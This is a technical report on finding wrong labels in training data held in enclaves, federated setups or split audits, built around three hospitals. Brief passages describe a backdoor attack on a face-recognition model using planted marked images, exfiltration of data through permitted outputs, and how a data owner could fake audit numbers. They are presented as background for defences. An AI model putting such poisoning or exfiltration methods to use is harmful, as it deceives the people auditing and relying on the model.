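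Here $N$ is the height of a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $w$ is the share of records that belong to it. Suppose 90% of the scans belong to a low curve with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.2, and 10% to a high curve with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.8. A scan with a loss of 0.9 then has about an 83% probability of belonging to the high curve, and one with a loss of 0.7 has about a 14% probability. Flagging every scan with a probability above 50% puts the cutoff at a loss of about 0.8. The weakness is that any scan with a high loss falls under the high curve, including hard scans with correct labels.

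Researchers developed most of these scores as part of training methods. Co-teaching (2018) trains two networks, and in each batch, each network learns only from the records that the other gives a low loss. DivideMix (2020) also trains two networks, but it uses the mixture to pick suspect records and keeps them as unlabeled data. O2U-net (2019) averages the loss while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, the size of the training steps. The area-under-the-margin method (2020) averages the logit margin, and Dataset Cartography (2020) averages the probability of the recorded label. The last three clean the data and then train again.

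### Random flips, paired flips and human mistakes

Results for these methods are hard to compare because their developers used different data and flagged different numbers of records. Pickler and colleagues, who first posted their benchmark in October 2025, gave every detector the same task in 17 settings, ten with images and seven with tables of numbers. In each setting, the detector ranked the training records and flagged a share equal to the true noise rate. The researchers then measured the false negative rate, the share of wrong labels that the detector missed.

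At this budget, the false negative rate is also the share of flags that are false. If 500 labels are wrong and a detector flags 500 records but misses 100 of the wrong labels, then 100 of its flags must be on correct labels, so both rates are 20%. The hospitals could not reproduce this budget exactly, because they don't know the true noise rate.

The benchmark includes three kinds of wrong label. A random flip replaces the label with any other class, chosen with equal probability. Paired flips send every wrong label in a class to the same other class, for example from cat to dog. The human mistakes come from several sources, including CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 that people relabeled. Its milder set has 9% wrong labels and its worst set has 40%. These are the false negative rates on CIFAR-10 images, in percent:

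| Score | 20% random flips | 20% paired flips | Human, 9% wrong | Human, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning, plain disagreement | 9.3 | 33.1 | 29.5 | 16.9 |
| Confident learning, prune by noise rate | 15.0 | 23.8 | 41.6 | 20.5 |
| Last-epoch loss | 9.0 | 13.3 | 33.9 | 15.8 |
| Mean loss | 7.5 | 15.6 | 26.3 | 17.2 |
| Mean logit margin | 7.1 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 13.1 |
| Mean probability with logit margin | 7.2 | 6.1 | 23.4 | 12.6 |

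The two confident learning rows use out-of-sample predictions, and the others use a single network's predictions for its own training images.

Random flips are easy to detect with almost any score. With ten classes and 20% random flips, each wrong class receives about 2% of a class's labels, so an ideal model gives a wrong label a probability of about 0.02. With paired flips, one wrong class receives the full 20%, and the probability rises to 0.20. By Gui and colleagues' formula, the largest error a model can make without disturbing the ranking of examples then falls from 0.39 to 0.30. A detector tested on random flips can therefore look better than it would be on structured mistakes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, plain disagreement missed 14% of random flips and 63% of paired flips. Mean probability with logit margin missed 9% of random flips and 18% of paired flips.

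Human mistakes probably resemble paired flips more than random ones, since people confuse particular classes. People also tend to mislabel images that are hard for the model too. The best score in the table missed 23% of the milder human mistakes. If the hospitals had 500 wrong labels and the same rate applied, the detector would miss about 117 of them and flag 117 correctly labeled scans. The miss rate is lower on the worst human labels, probably because hard images with correct labels make up a smaller share of a much longer list of flagged images.

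With two classes, every flip is a paired flip, but the difficulty of finding the wrong labels still varies between datasets. The benchmark has two binary datasets, each with 20% of the labels flipped. Mean probability missed 11% of the wrong labels in records of credit card fraud and only 0.2% in descriptions of edible and poisonous mushrooms. Using the loss or the margin instead made no difference on either dataset.

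Confident learning selects a set of suspects before ranking them, so comparing methods at a fixed quota might be unfair to it. Pickler and colleagues checked this by flagging however many records confident learning selected, then flagging the same number by mean probability. Mean probability still missed fewer mislabeled records. It missed 1.8% on paired flips and 31% on the milder human labels, compared with 7.3% and 42% for confident learning with prune by noise rate.

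Cross-validation did not consistently help. For the mean logit margin, out-of-sample predictions raised the false negative rate from 8% to 19% on paired flips in CIFAR-10. Pickler and colleagues suggest this may be because each fold's model learns from less data and because a more confident model in one fold can distort the combined ranking. On the three datasets with heavy memorization, out-of-sample predictions improved the scores that use only one epoch, but averaging over epochs helped more. In a dataset of human movements, the last-epoch loss missed 34% of the wrong labels, while the mean loss over epochs missed 5%.

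Mean probability with logit margin was near the top in most settings, which matters when nobody can look at the flags and switch to another detector. Using some verified labels to choose the best range of epochs improved it only slightly, so the hospitals would lose little by using the default. But on fetal heart-rate recordings, it missed 31% of the wrong labels, while a method that clusters losses or margins over time missed as few as 21%. In one clothing category where 1,185 of 1,334 labels were wrong, most detectors did no better than chance.

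In *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026) tried to automate the choice of detector. They trained a small network to weight eight detectors according to 19 properties of a dataset, such as the number of classes and how unequal their sizes are. The network needs no verified labels for the new dataset, so it could run in the enclave. On average, the weighted mix performed about as well as confident learning alone, doing better on some datasets and worse on others.

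### Reading a model that has already memorized

An auditor who has only the finished model and its training data has no earlier epochs to average. Li, Fan and colleagues designed the label-swap audit for this situation in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (November 2026). The audit uses each record's gradient, the list of changes to the model's weights that would most quickly reduce the loss on that record. Once the model has memorized a record, the loss is tiny, so the gradient is tiny too. But the gradient's pattern, meaning which weights it would change most, still depends on both the image and the label.

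The audit keeps the pattern and discards the size:

$$q_i(y) = \frac{|g_i(y)|}{\lVert g_i(y)\rVert_1}$$

Here $g_i(y)$ is the gradient of record $i$ with label $y$. The software takes the absolute value of each entry and divides it by the sum of the absolute values. Li and colleagues call the result the gradient allocation. If a gradient of (4, 2, 1, 1) shrinks to (0.04, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01), its allocation remains (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125). In practice, memorization also changes the pattern somewhat, but much less than it changes the size.

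The software next averages the allocations of all records with the same recorded label. It then compares each record's allocation with each class average using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. The margin for a label is the similarity to that label's class minus the highest similarity to any other class. Finally, the software replaces the recorded label with that of the most similar other class, recomputes the allocation and flags the record if the margin has increased.

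Suppose a malignant scan is labeled "benign". Its allocation has a similarity of 0.70 to the benign average and 0.75 to the malignant one, a margin of −0.05. With the label changed to "malignant", the similarities are 0.90 to the malignant average and 0.60 to the benign one, a margin of 0.30. The software flags the scan because the swap improves the fit. A correctly labeled benign scan would usually fit worse after the swap. The software compares two margins for the same record, so nobody has to set a cutoff.

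Li and colleagues trained two types of pretrained image network for 40 epochs, until they predicted 99–100% of the wrong labels. They measured separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, the gradient allocation kept an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of training. The loss and two scores based on gradient size fell to between 0.73 and 0.76. For one of the networks, the AUCs before and after memorization were:

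| Labels | Loss, epoch 2 | Label swap, epoch 2 | Loss, epoch 40 | Label swap, epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random flips | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.929 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, human, 9% wrong | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.880 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10, human, 40% wrong | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.757 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-100, human, 40% wrong | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.799 | 0.912 |

The effect of memorization is even clearer in how often the network's predictions simply disagree with the labels. On the worst CIFAR-10 labels, they disagreed with 39.5% of the labels after two epochs, close to the true noise rate, and with 0.6% after forty.

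In all four rows, the ordinary loss at epoch 2 separates wrong labels from correct ones better than the label-swap audit at epoch 40. The hospitals control the training program, so they can record the early losses and may not need the audit. The audit is more useful when a model is supplied without its training history.

The audit also did well on flips between similar classes, such as truck to automobile. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped this way, its AUC after memorization was 0.992, compared with 0.809 for the loss and 0.919 for confident learning. The audit was weaker on text, where its average AUC over nine combinations of language model and dataset was 0.72, compared with 0.56 for the loss.

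In practice, the class averages need about 50 records per class to be reliable. Batch normalization, a common network component, also poses a problem because it rescales each record's values using the other records in its batch. This would mix the gradients of different records, so Li and colleagues used networks without it.

### What each score needs

Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023), in *AQuA*, a benchmark of label-error detectors, classify detectors partly by the access to a model they require. Some use only its predictions, while others need its logits or gradients. When the model is available matters as well:

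| Score | What the software must have | Extra training runs to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Last-epoch loss or margin | Final model, before heavy memorization | None |
| Mean loss, mean margin or mean probability | Output from every epoch | None |
| Two-component mixture | Losses from before heavy memorization | None |
| TracIn | Gradients at several checkpoints | None |
| Confident learning | Out-of-sample probabilities | One per fold |
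| Label-swap audit | Final model and its gradients | None |

TracIn, an older method, scores each record by how much a training step on it would reduce its own loss, summed over several checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). With five checkpoints, it reached an AUC of 0.934 on the worst CIFAR-10 labels.

The averaged scores don't require saved models. For mean probability, the program can keep a running total for each scan and class, which is 20,000 numbers for the hospitals' 10,000 scans and two classes. Confident learning costs far more. In Li and colleagues' tests, training its four models took about 23 minutes on one graphics processor, while the label-swap audit checked 5,000 images in 14 seconds. (The party that holds the records can also compute the audit's numbers itself and pass on only those.)

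Before training begins, the hospitals must decide to record the running totals. If the program keeps only the final model, they will have to repeat the training to recover the early predictions.

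## Where the scores are computed when the records stay hidden

Every detector described so far needs software that can read the records. The three hospitals can pool their encrypted scans in one enclave and run the detector there. Alternatively, each hospital can run a detector on its own scans, or it can compute a few numbers per scan and send them to an outside auditor, who decides which scans to flag. These arrangements differ in what the detector can use and in what leaves the hospital:

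| | Pooled enclave | Detection at each site | Split audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector can use | All 10,000 scans | One hospital's scans and a shared model | Eight numbers for each of one hospital's scans |
| Who applies the rule | The agreed program | The hospital's own software | The auditor |
| What leaves | Agreed totals and the final model | Model updates and a few statistics | The eight numbers and a few totals per class |
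| Others must trust | The chip maker and the agreed code | Each hospital's software | Each hospital's numbers |

### One enclave with all the records

An enclave can decrypt the scans and work on them directly. *MammothDP* (2026), a paper on training decision trees privately, gives this as the enclave's advantage over computing on encrypted data. The agreed program can therefore run ordinary five-fold confident learning on all 10,000 scans.

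Most of the added work is the extra training. Training five models on 8,000 scans each takes as much work as four runs on all 10,000, so the hospitals do the equivalent of about five full runs, including the final model. In general, *k* folds add the equivalent of *k* − 1 full runs, while the mean-probability score adds none.

The enclave also slows each run. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) measured the slowdown for an image network with ten convolutional layers. Training took 6% longer with two of these layers inside the enclave and 22% longer with all ten. At 22%, the hospitals' five runs would take about as long as six ordinary ones. Enclaves at the time had 128 MB of protected memory and could not use graphics processors. Some graphics processors, such as the H100, now have their own enclaves. *An Approach to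 Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says an enclave could in principle cover a model's whole life cycle, including training.

Secure multi-party computation uses cryptography instead of a trusted chip to let parties jointly compute a result without showing each other their data. But *SecDVA* (2026), which describes a system for assessing data before a sale, reports that any training inside such a protocol makes it hard to keep the system efficient. Cross-validation would be an especially poor fit because it trains several models.

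The program releases only what its code writes out. For the hospitals, this could be the total number of flags, the confident joint, the estimated noise rate, the transition matrix and a model trained on the cleaned data. None of these totals identifies a particular scan, but a more detailed table might. If Hospital C sent three scans labeled "inflamed" and the program reported three flags for that hospital and class, readers would know that all three were flagged. The program could withhold any count based on fewer than, say, ten scans. The released model can also reveal something about its training data, so Allen and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the model.

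These limits hold only if the hospitals check the code. *Citadel* (2021), an earlier enclave system, describes how a malicious model owner's code could compress users' data and send it out through a permitted output channel. A "noise rate" with thousands of decimal places could carry part of a scan in the same way, so the agreed program should also restrict each output to a fixed format. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) likewise notes that the signed hash used in attestation identifies the software, but the protection depends on what that software does.

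### Published enclave work on wrong labels

Very little research combines enclaves with label cleaning. The closest paper by topic is *Robust (Deep) Learning Framework Against Dirty Labels and Beyond*, from TU Delft and its partners (Ghiassi, Younesian and colleagues, 2019). One of its methods trains two networks and discards a record if both disagree with its label. With 30% of CIFAR-10 labels randomly flipped, this raised accuracy from 56% to 74%, compared with 81% when every label was correct. The method starts from a batch of records with verified labels, and the paper's other two methods rely on human experts, but the hospitals have neither. The paper discusses enclaves separately, as a vision for future systems. It lists obstacles such as small protected memory and differences between chips, but reports no experiment inside an enclave.

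Gu and colleagues ran their system, CalTrain, in enclaves, but it looks for bad records only after the finished model has made a mistake. For each training record, an enclave computes a fingerprint (the output of the network's second-to-last layer). A database outside the enclave stores the fingerprint with the label, the contributor's name and a hash of the record. When a user reports a wrong prediction, the system searches the training records labeled with the predicted class for those with the most similar fingerprints. The contributors of those records must then hand over the originals, and the hashes show whether they are the records used in training.

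Gu and colleagues tested CalTrain on a face-recognition model that an attacker had trained to identify anyone as a particular actor if the photo carried a certain mark. Of the nine training images closest to one marked photo of an actress, three were women's faces that the original dataset had mislabeled as the actor, and the rest were images the attacker had planted. The researchers confirmed this by looking at the images, a step the hospitals' rules forbid. CalTrain's contributors also encrypt only the images and reveal the labels, which for cancer scans would disclose the diagnoses.

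Other papers discuss data quality without testing for label errors. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) says in passing that enclaves can check whether a dataset is trustworthy and useful. Its own safeguard prevents changes to the data after upload, which would also preserve any wrong labels. *Privacy-Preserving Data Quality Assessment for Time-Series IoT Sensors* (2025) computes quality measures for sensor data without human judgment or a reference dataset.

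No one appears to have published a test of confident learning or a loss-based detector on pooled records inside an enclave. The enclave probably has little effect on which records are flagged, because the same code runs on the same decrypted data. In Gu and colleagues' tests, an 18-layer network reached about 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 both with and without the enclave. The rest of the procedure, in which software must act on flags that no one can review, remains untested.

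### Detection at each hospital

If the hospitals don't want to pool their scans even in an enclave, they can use federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of a shared model on its own scans and sends only the updated model to a server. The server averages the updates into a new shared model, and the process repeats. The scans stay at the hospitals, but the updates can still reveal private data, since attackers have reconstructed training records from gradients.

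Running confident learning separately at each hospital works badly if a hospital has few scans of some class. Suppose Hospital C has only four scans labeled benign, one of them wrongly, and the model gives them benign probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10. The benign threshold is 0.70, but it would be 0.90 without the wrong label. In a set of 400 benign-labeled scans with a similar average, one such error would move the threshold by only 0.002. If Hospital C had no benign-labeled scans, it would have no benign threshold, and no scan could count as probably benign.

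Having few errors is also a problem, because the confident joint estimates error rates by counting them. Suppose doctors label 2% of malignant scans benign, and a hospital has 100 malignant scans. It will have two such errors on average, but there is a 13% chance of none and a 14% chance of four or more. Even a perfect count could give an estimate of 0% or 4%, and two false flags would double the expected count.

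*FedEFC* (Yu, Ahn and Kang, 2025) adapts confident learning's counts to this setting. In each round, the sites report to the server how often the shared model agrees with their recorded labels. If the average does not improve for several rounds (six for CIFAR-10), the method treats this as a sign that the model is starting to memorize wrong labels. From then on, each site builds its own table of counts, using the shared model's predictions and confident learning's class thresholds. The shared model has learned from far more data than any one site could supply, but its predictions are not strictly out-of-sample because it has also trained on each site's records.

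FedEFC corrects the loss rather than flagging or removing records. Each site turns its counts into a transition matrix, which the software uses to convert the model's probabilities for the true class into probabilities for the recorded label before it computes the loss. This technique is called forward correction. Suppose the model gives a scan a 0.90 probability of being malignant, and doctors label 91% of malignant scans and 4% of benign scans "malignant". The probability of the label "malignant" is then 0.90 × 0.91 + 0.10 × 0.04, or about 0.82, and the probability of "benign" is about 0.18. If the recorded label is "benign", the loss is 1.73, compared with 2.30 without the correction, so a probable mistake has less influence on training.

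(The paper's printed formula divides each count by the total for its recorded label. Forward correction needs the total for the true class instead, as in Northcutt and colleagues' transition matrix, so anyone implementing FedEFC should check this step.)

When sites hold very few classes, Yu and colleagues also weight the counts by how common each class is at the site. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 sites and 20% wrong labels. These are the final models' accuracies on correctly labeled test images, in percent:

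| Method | About 8 of 10 classes per site | About 5 | About 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.6 | 78.5 | 61.3 |
| Confident learning, suspects removed | 88.0 | 80.2 | 62.5 |
| Forward correction without the counts | 82.8 | 80.6 | 70.8 |
| FedEFC | 88.4 | 86.8 | 70.6 |
| Plain averaging, all labels correct | 90.7 | 88.9 | 80.4 |

Accuracy falls from left to right even when every label is correct (last row), so wrong labels explain only part of the decline. But confident learning's shortfall against that row also grows, from under 3 points to 18. With about two classes per site, removing suspect records is barely better than doing nothing. FedEFC does much better there, but so does ordinary forward correction, so the counts seem to add nothing in that column. They help most with about five classes per site.

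### Sorting sites before records

Some federated methods first estimate which contributors have reliable labels, then use those contributors to correct the others' labels. *FedSIR* (Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) bases this estimate on features, the lists of numbers a network computes from an image before it assigns a class. At each site, the software finds the main direction of the features for each recorded class and measures the similarity between every pair of directions, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel). Wrong labels mix images from different classes, which makes the directions more alike.

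Each site sends the server its average similarity and average squared similarity. If a site has three classes with similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the two averages are 0.20 and about 0.05. If wrong labels raise the similarities to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the averages become 0.60 and about 0.37. The server fits a two-component mixture to the averages from all the sites and classifies one group of sites as clean and the other as noisy.

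The clean sites then supply reference directions for each class, and the noisy sites use these to correct their labels. One test finds the class whose main direction best matches the image's features. Another finds the class whose secondary directions overlap least with those features. The software changes a label only if both tests give the same class.

In one experiment on CIFAR-10, three of ten sites had only correct labels and the others had random flips. With a 90% noise rate, FedSIR reached 83.2% accuracy and plain averaging reached 40.2%. At 30% noise the difference was small, 84.1% against 83.1%. Using only the three clean sites gave 78.7%, so the noisy sites still contributed useful images even at 90% noise. In a separate test, leaving out the relabeling lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 80.0% at 90% noise, but by less than 0.1 points at 30%, which suggests that relabeling matters only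 when noise is extreme.

The three hospitals could hardly use this method. Fitting two groups to three points would be close to guesswork, and could put a hospital with accurate labels but unusual patients in the noisy group. With only benign and malignant scans, there is just one pair of directions, so the second number is the square of the first. FedSIR excludes any site with fewer than two classes from the sorting. Its main tests use only random label flips, and Gholami and colleagues leave more structured errors to future work.

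Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) judge records directly in *FedRG*. They argue that loss is misleading when sites hold different mixtures of classes, because a local model gives high losses to records from its rare classes even when their labels are right. FedRG therefore first learns to group images without using labels, by training the network to give two altered copies of the same image similar features. It then checks whether a record belongs to the groups typical of its recorded class.

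Suppose 80% of a hospital's benign-labeled scans belong to group 1, 15% to group 2 and 5% to group 3. A benign-labeled scan that is 90% in group 1 and 10% in group 2 gets a consistency score of 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.15, or about 0.74. One that is 10% in group 1 and 90% in group 3 scores about 0.13, which makes its label suspect. The score compares each record with others with the same label, so it still depends on those labels being mostly right.

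The methods differ in how much reliable data they take for granted:

| Method | What it uses to judge labels | Reliable labels it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| FedEFC | Confident-learning counts at each site | No clean site |
| FedRG | Agreement between label-free groups and labels | No clean site for its score |
| FedSIR | Similarity between class directions | Some clean sites that together cover the classes |
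| FedCorr | Differences in the sites' predictions, then loss | Some sites with entirely correct labels |
| RHFL and FedNed | Comparison with data on the server | A perfectly labeled dataset on the server |

The entry on FedCorr's assumption is based on Yu and colleagues, and the last row is based on *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compares 18 methods. Researchers who expect some clean sites may not know which ones they are. *Labeling Chaos to Learning Harmony* (2022) suggests only that a few sites may be clean, and estimates a noise level for every site. The hospitals have no reason to assume that any of them is free of errors.

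Methods that share more information can expose more about the records. In *Robust Federated Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020), sites share the average features of each class so that their models learn similar boundaries between classes. Jiang and colleagues report a later objection that these averages carry sensitive information. If a hospital has only one scan in the inflamed class, the average it shares for that class is that scan's features.

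### The owner computes and an auditor decides

The label-swap audit flags a scan if its gradient pattern fits better after the software switches the label to the most similar other class. In the split form of the audit, the hospital sends numbers about each scan to an outside auditor. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* shows that the auditor can reproduce every flag exactly from these numbers.

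The hospital first runs the finished model on its own scans and adds up the gradient patterns of all scans with the same label. It keeps these class sums. For each scan, it then computes:

- the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) between the scan's pattern under its recorded label and each of the *K* class sums;
- the same *K* inner products for its pattern under the alternative label;
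- the squared length of each of the two patterns;
- the recorded label and the alternative label.

This makes 2*K* + 4 numbers per record, or 8 for the hospitals' two classes. For CIFAR-10 it is 24, compared with 3,072 color values in each image. The hospital also sends the length of each class sum and the number of scans in it.

The squared lengths let the auditor avoid comparing a scan with an average that includes the scan itself. If $q$ is the scan's pattern and $S$ is the sum for its recorded class, the similarity to the rest of the class is

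$$\cos(q, S-q) = \frac{q\cdot S - \lVert q\rVert^2}{\lVert q\rVert\,\sqrt{\lVert S\rVert^2 - 2\,q\cdot S + \lVert q\rVert^2}}$$

Everything on the right-hand side is in the hospital's message or follows from it.

A version of the audit that uses only the features and probabilities at the end of the network needs less computation, but it fails once the model has memorized the wrong labels. Across 11 image settings, its AUC fell from 0.957 after two epochs to 0.654 at the end of training. The full audit, which uses gradients from four of the network's blocks, still reached 0.958.

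Li and colleagues also tested whether someone could rebuild the images from the numbers. They gave the attacker more than an auditor would have: the trained model, the class sums and a set of labeled images of the same kind. The attacker computed the numbers for those images, trained a decoder network to turn the numbers back into images, and applied the decoder to the owner's data.

The decoder's pictures were no closer to the originals than the average image of the recorded class. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for closer matches, was 12.4 decibels, compared with 12.6 for the class average. For 0.67% of the images, the decoded picture was closer to its own original than to any of 999 other images. The rate would be 0.1% by chance, and it was 3.0% when the decoder had the network's final features.

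The numbers therefore reveal a little about individual images, and probably more when there are many classes. In one setting with 100 classes, where each message has 204 numbers, the decoder picked out 2.3% of the images. The hospitals' eight numbers should reveal less, but the test used one type of decoder on small photos. Li and colleagues name formal guarantees, such as differential privacy, as a next step. The message also openly includes the recorded label and a suggested alternative, so an auditor who could match a scan's number to a patient would learn the diagnosis and that it might be wrong.

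### If the owner sends false numbers

In the split audit, the auditor trusts the owner's numbers. Suppose Hospital C's scan has a margin of −0.05 under its recorded label and 0.30 under the other one, so the auditor should flag it. If the hospital changes the inner products so that the two margins swap, the auditor won't flag it.

The auditor can catch careless changes because the numbers must agree with one another. For each class, the inner products between the class sum and the patterns of that class's scans must add up to the squared length of the sum. Changing the numbers for a few scans without adjusting the rest would break this rule. But the hospital can satisfy it by running the real program on altered labels. It could audit itself in private, switch every flagged label, run the audit again and send only the second set of numbers. Those numbers would be consistent and produce few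 flags.

To prevent this, the auditor needs proof that the numbers come from the agreed code and from the records used in training. The hospital could run its part of the audit in an enclave, whose attestation would identify the code. If each hospital had also registered a hash of every scan together with its label before training, the enclave could reject any record that didn't match. This check would use CalTrain's way of tying records to a training run and would stop Hospital C from switching its labels just for the audit.

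Cryptography can also force a party to follow the agreed steps. *PrivaDE* (Wong and Ciampi, 2025) lets a model owner and a data owner jointly compute how useful a dataset would be without fully revealing the model, the records or the labels. The protocol protects against parties that cheat during the computation, and its online part takes up to 15 minutes for models with millions of parameters. It doesn't flag individual labels, so the label-swap rule would need its own protocol. Neither an enclave nor such a protocol would stop Hospital C from changing its labels before registering them.

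## How many flags are right

Some flags will fall on correct labels even if every hospital supplies its records honestly and the agreed program runs as written. Precision, the share of flags that fall on wrong labels, depends on how good the detector is and how many labels are wrong.

### The effect of the noise rate

Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.9 and a false-flag rate of 0.02, so it flags 90% of the wrong labels and 2% of the right ones. With noise rate $\rho$, recall $R$ and false-flag rate $F$, its precision $P$ is

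$$P = \frac{\rho R}{\rho R + (1-\rho)F}$$

The numerator is the share of all records that are mislabeled and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are correctly labeled but flagged. The table gives the average results for 10,000 scans. Its last column is the reading, the detector's estimate of the noise rate, which here is the share of scans it flags.

| Noise rate | Wrong labels flagged | Right labels flagged | Precision | Reading |
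|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 180 of 9,000 | 83% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 450 of 500 | 190 of 9,500 | 70% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 31% | 2.9% |
| 0.15% | 13.5 of 15 | 200 of 9,985 | 6% | 2.1% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Precision falls because the number of false flags hardly changes while wrong labels become scarce. The share of labels flagged also becomes uninformative because it can't fall below about 2%. The detector would flag 200 of the 10,000 labels even if all of them were right.

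When errors are rare, lowering the false-flag rate improves precision much more than raising recall does. At 1% noise, perfect recall would raise precision only from 31% to 34%, but halving the false-flag rate would raise it to 48%.

In real detectors, these two rates change with the share of wrong labels. Confident learning estimates the number of errors before it flags anything, and a model trained on cleaner labels makes fewer mistakes. The results in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* imply that confident learning flagged 3.6% of the correct labels in CIFAR-10 when 58% of the labels were randomly wrong, and 1.0% when 20% were. It flagged 0.3% when no errors were added. Precision therefore still falls as errors become rarer, but more slowly than in the table.

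### An accurate reading with many false flags

There are two ways to count the wrong labels that a detector flags among $n$ records. One is to multiply the number of wrong labels, $n\rho$, by the recall. The other is to multiply the number of flags, $n$ times the reading, by the precision. The two products must be equal, so

$$\text{reading} = \rho\,\frac{R}{P}$$

The share of records flagged equals the noise rate whenever precision equals recall, even if both are low. If 500 of 10,000 scans had wrong labels and a program flagged 500 scans at random, it would catch about 25 of the mislabeled ones. Its precision and recall would both be about 5%, but the share it flagged would still equal the noise rate.

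The result was less extreme on Food-101N, a collection of web photos, each labeled with the dish someone searched for. Li and colleagues used labels that people had checked, and 19.2% of those in their test were wrong. Confident learning flagged 19.8%, with a precision of 0.46. At these rates, 10,000 photos would have 1,980 flags, of which 1,067 would be on correct labels. The detector would also miss 1,007 of the 1,920 wrong labels, so the false flags and misses nearly cancel out in the total.

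The estimated error rate is too low when precision is higher than recall. On the milder human labels for CIFAR-10, confident learning estimated a rate of 5.8% when the true rate was 8.3%. Its precision was 0.92, so by the identity its recall was only 0.64.

The hospitals would see the reading but none of the three quantities on the right-hand side. Even knowing the true noise rate would not settle the precision. If it were 5% and the reading were 6%, precision could be at most 5/6, or 83%, because recall can't exceed 1, but it could be far lower. (Estimating these rates on sealed data takes additional tests, which a later section covers.)

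### What human checkers confirmed in 2021

The broadest evidence on how many flags survive a human check comes from the 2021 test-set study by Northcutt and colleagues, in which five crowd workers judged each flagged record. The workers checked every flag in eight datasets and a random sample in the two largest, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews. They confirmed 51% of the flags on average across the ten datasets, but the results varied widely:

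| Dataset | Flags checked | Confirmed as wrong | Share confirmed | Majority for the proposed class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% | 10 |
| Caltech-256 (photos) | 2,360 | 458 | 19% | 221 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 275 | 54 | 20% | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 (photos) | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 318 |
| ImageNet (photos) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 1,428 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 173 |
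| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 73% | 302 |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 1,047 |
| 20news (forum posts) | 93 | 82 | 88% | 22 |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% | – |

MNIST fits the base-rate calculation, with 15 confirmed errors in 10,000 images, a rate of 0.15%. But the noise rate doesn't fully explain why the share of flags upheld varies so much between datasets. Confirmed errors made up about 1.4% of AudioSet and 1.5% of Caltech-256, yet the workers upheld 90% of the flags in AudioSet and 19% in Caltech-256. AudioSet had 32 false flags, while Caltech-256 had 1,902. The average of 51% is therefore a poor guess for any one dataset, and none of the ten contains medical images.

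Northcutt and colleagues trace confident learning's mistakes to errors in the predicted probabilities. Suppose the threshold for malignant is 0.65. Confident learning misses a malignant tumor labeled benign if the model gives it a malignant probability below 0.65 when it should be 0.91. A correctly labeled benign scan can be falsely flagged if the model gives it a probability above 0.65 when it should be 0.04. Large overestimates like this tend to occur on odd records, such as a badly drawn 5, a shapeless doodle that could be a potato, or a drinking straw used as a pole in a miniature village.

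The workers' verdicts have limits too, because a label counted as wrong when the workers failed to agree on it, even if they didn't agree that it was wrong. In IMDB, where a review is either positive or negative, 552 of the 725 "errors" had no majority for any answer. The same was true of 32 of the 54 errors in CIFAR-10, and of about a third of all confirmed errors in the nine datasets with a breakdown.

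Workers could also agree on a wrong answer. One ImageNet photo had the label "tick", and the software proposed "scorpion". The animal is neither of these but a camel spider, and the workers got it wrong. They spent about five seconds on each image and saw only the two candidate classes.

To check the crowd, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, spending 67 seconds on each and looking up unfamiliar classes. They took one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes and one flagged image from each class that had any. The experts disagreed at first on 23% of the images and settled those together. They rejected 41% of the flagged labels, and the crowd rejected 42% on the same images, which supports the crowd's total. But the experts preferred the software's proposed class for 18% of the flagged images, while the crowd preferred it for 25%.

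The experts also rejected 16% of the *unflagged* labels, so a flagged label was only 2.6 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. More than half of these missed errors were photos that showed both candidate classes, which are arguably ambiguous rather than mislabeled. Northcutt and colleagues counted them all as errors and estimated that ImageNet's true error rate was closer to 20% than to the 6% the crowd had confirmed.

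On that count, the flags caught 2,916 confirmed errors and missed about 7,100, a recall of roughly 29%. With a precision of 54%, the identity gives a reading of about 11%, which matches the 5,440 flags among 50,000 images. The reading was about half the true rate, and no one would have known without checking unflagged images.

### Newer tests with known errors

In the November 2026 tests by Li and colleagues, confident learning looks much better. They used Cleanlab's implementation with four-fold cross-validation and a pretrained image network, and compared the flags with known true labels. Mean precision over 11 noisy settings was 0.85. These are some of the results:

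| Labels | True noise rate | Reading | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one random annotator per image | 5.2% | 4.1% | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, milder human labels | 8.3% | 5.8% | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, worst human labels | 39.4% | 34.3% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, random flips | 19.7% | 22.9% | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 41.3% | 34.7% | 0.84 |
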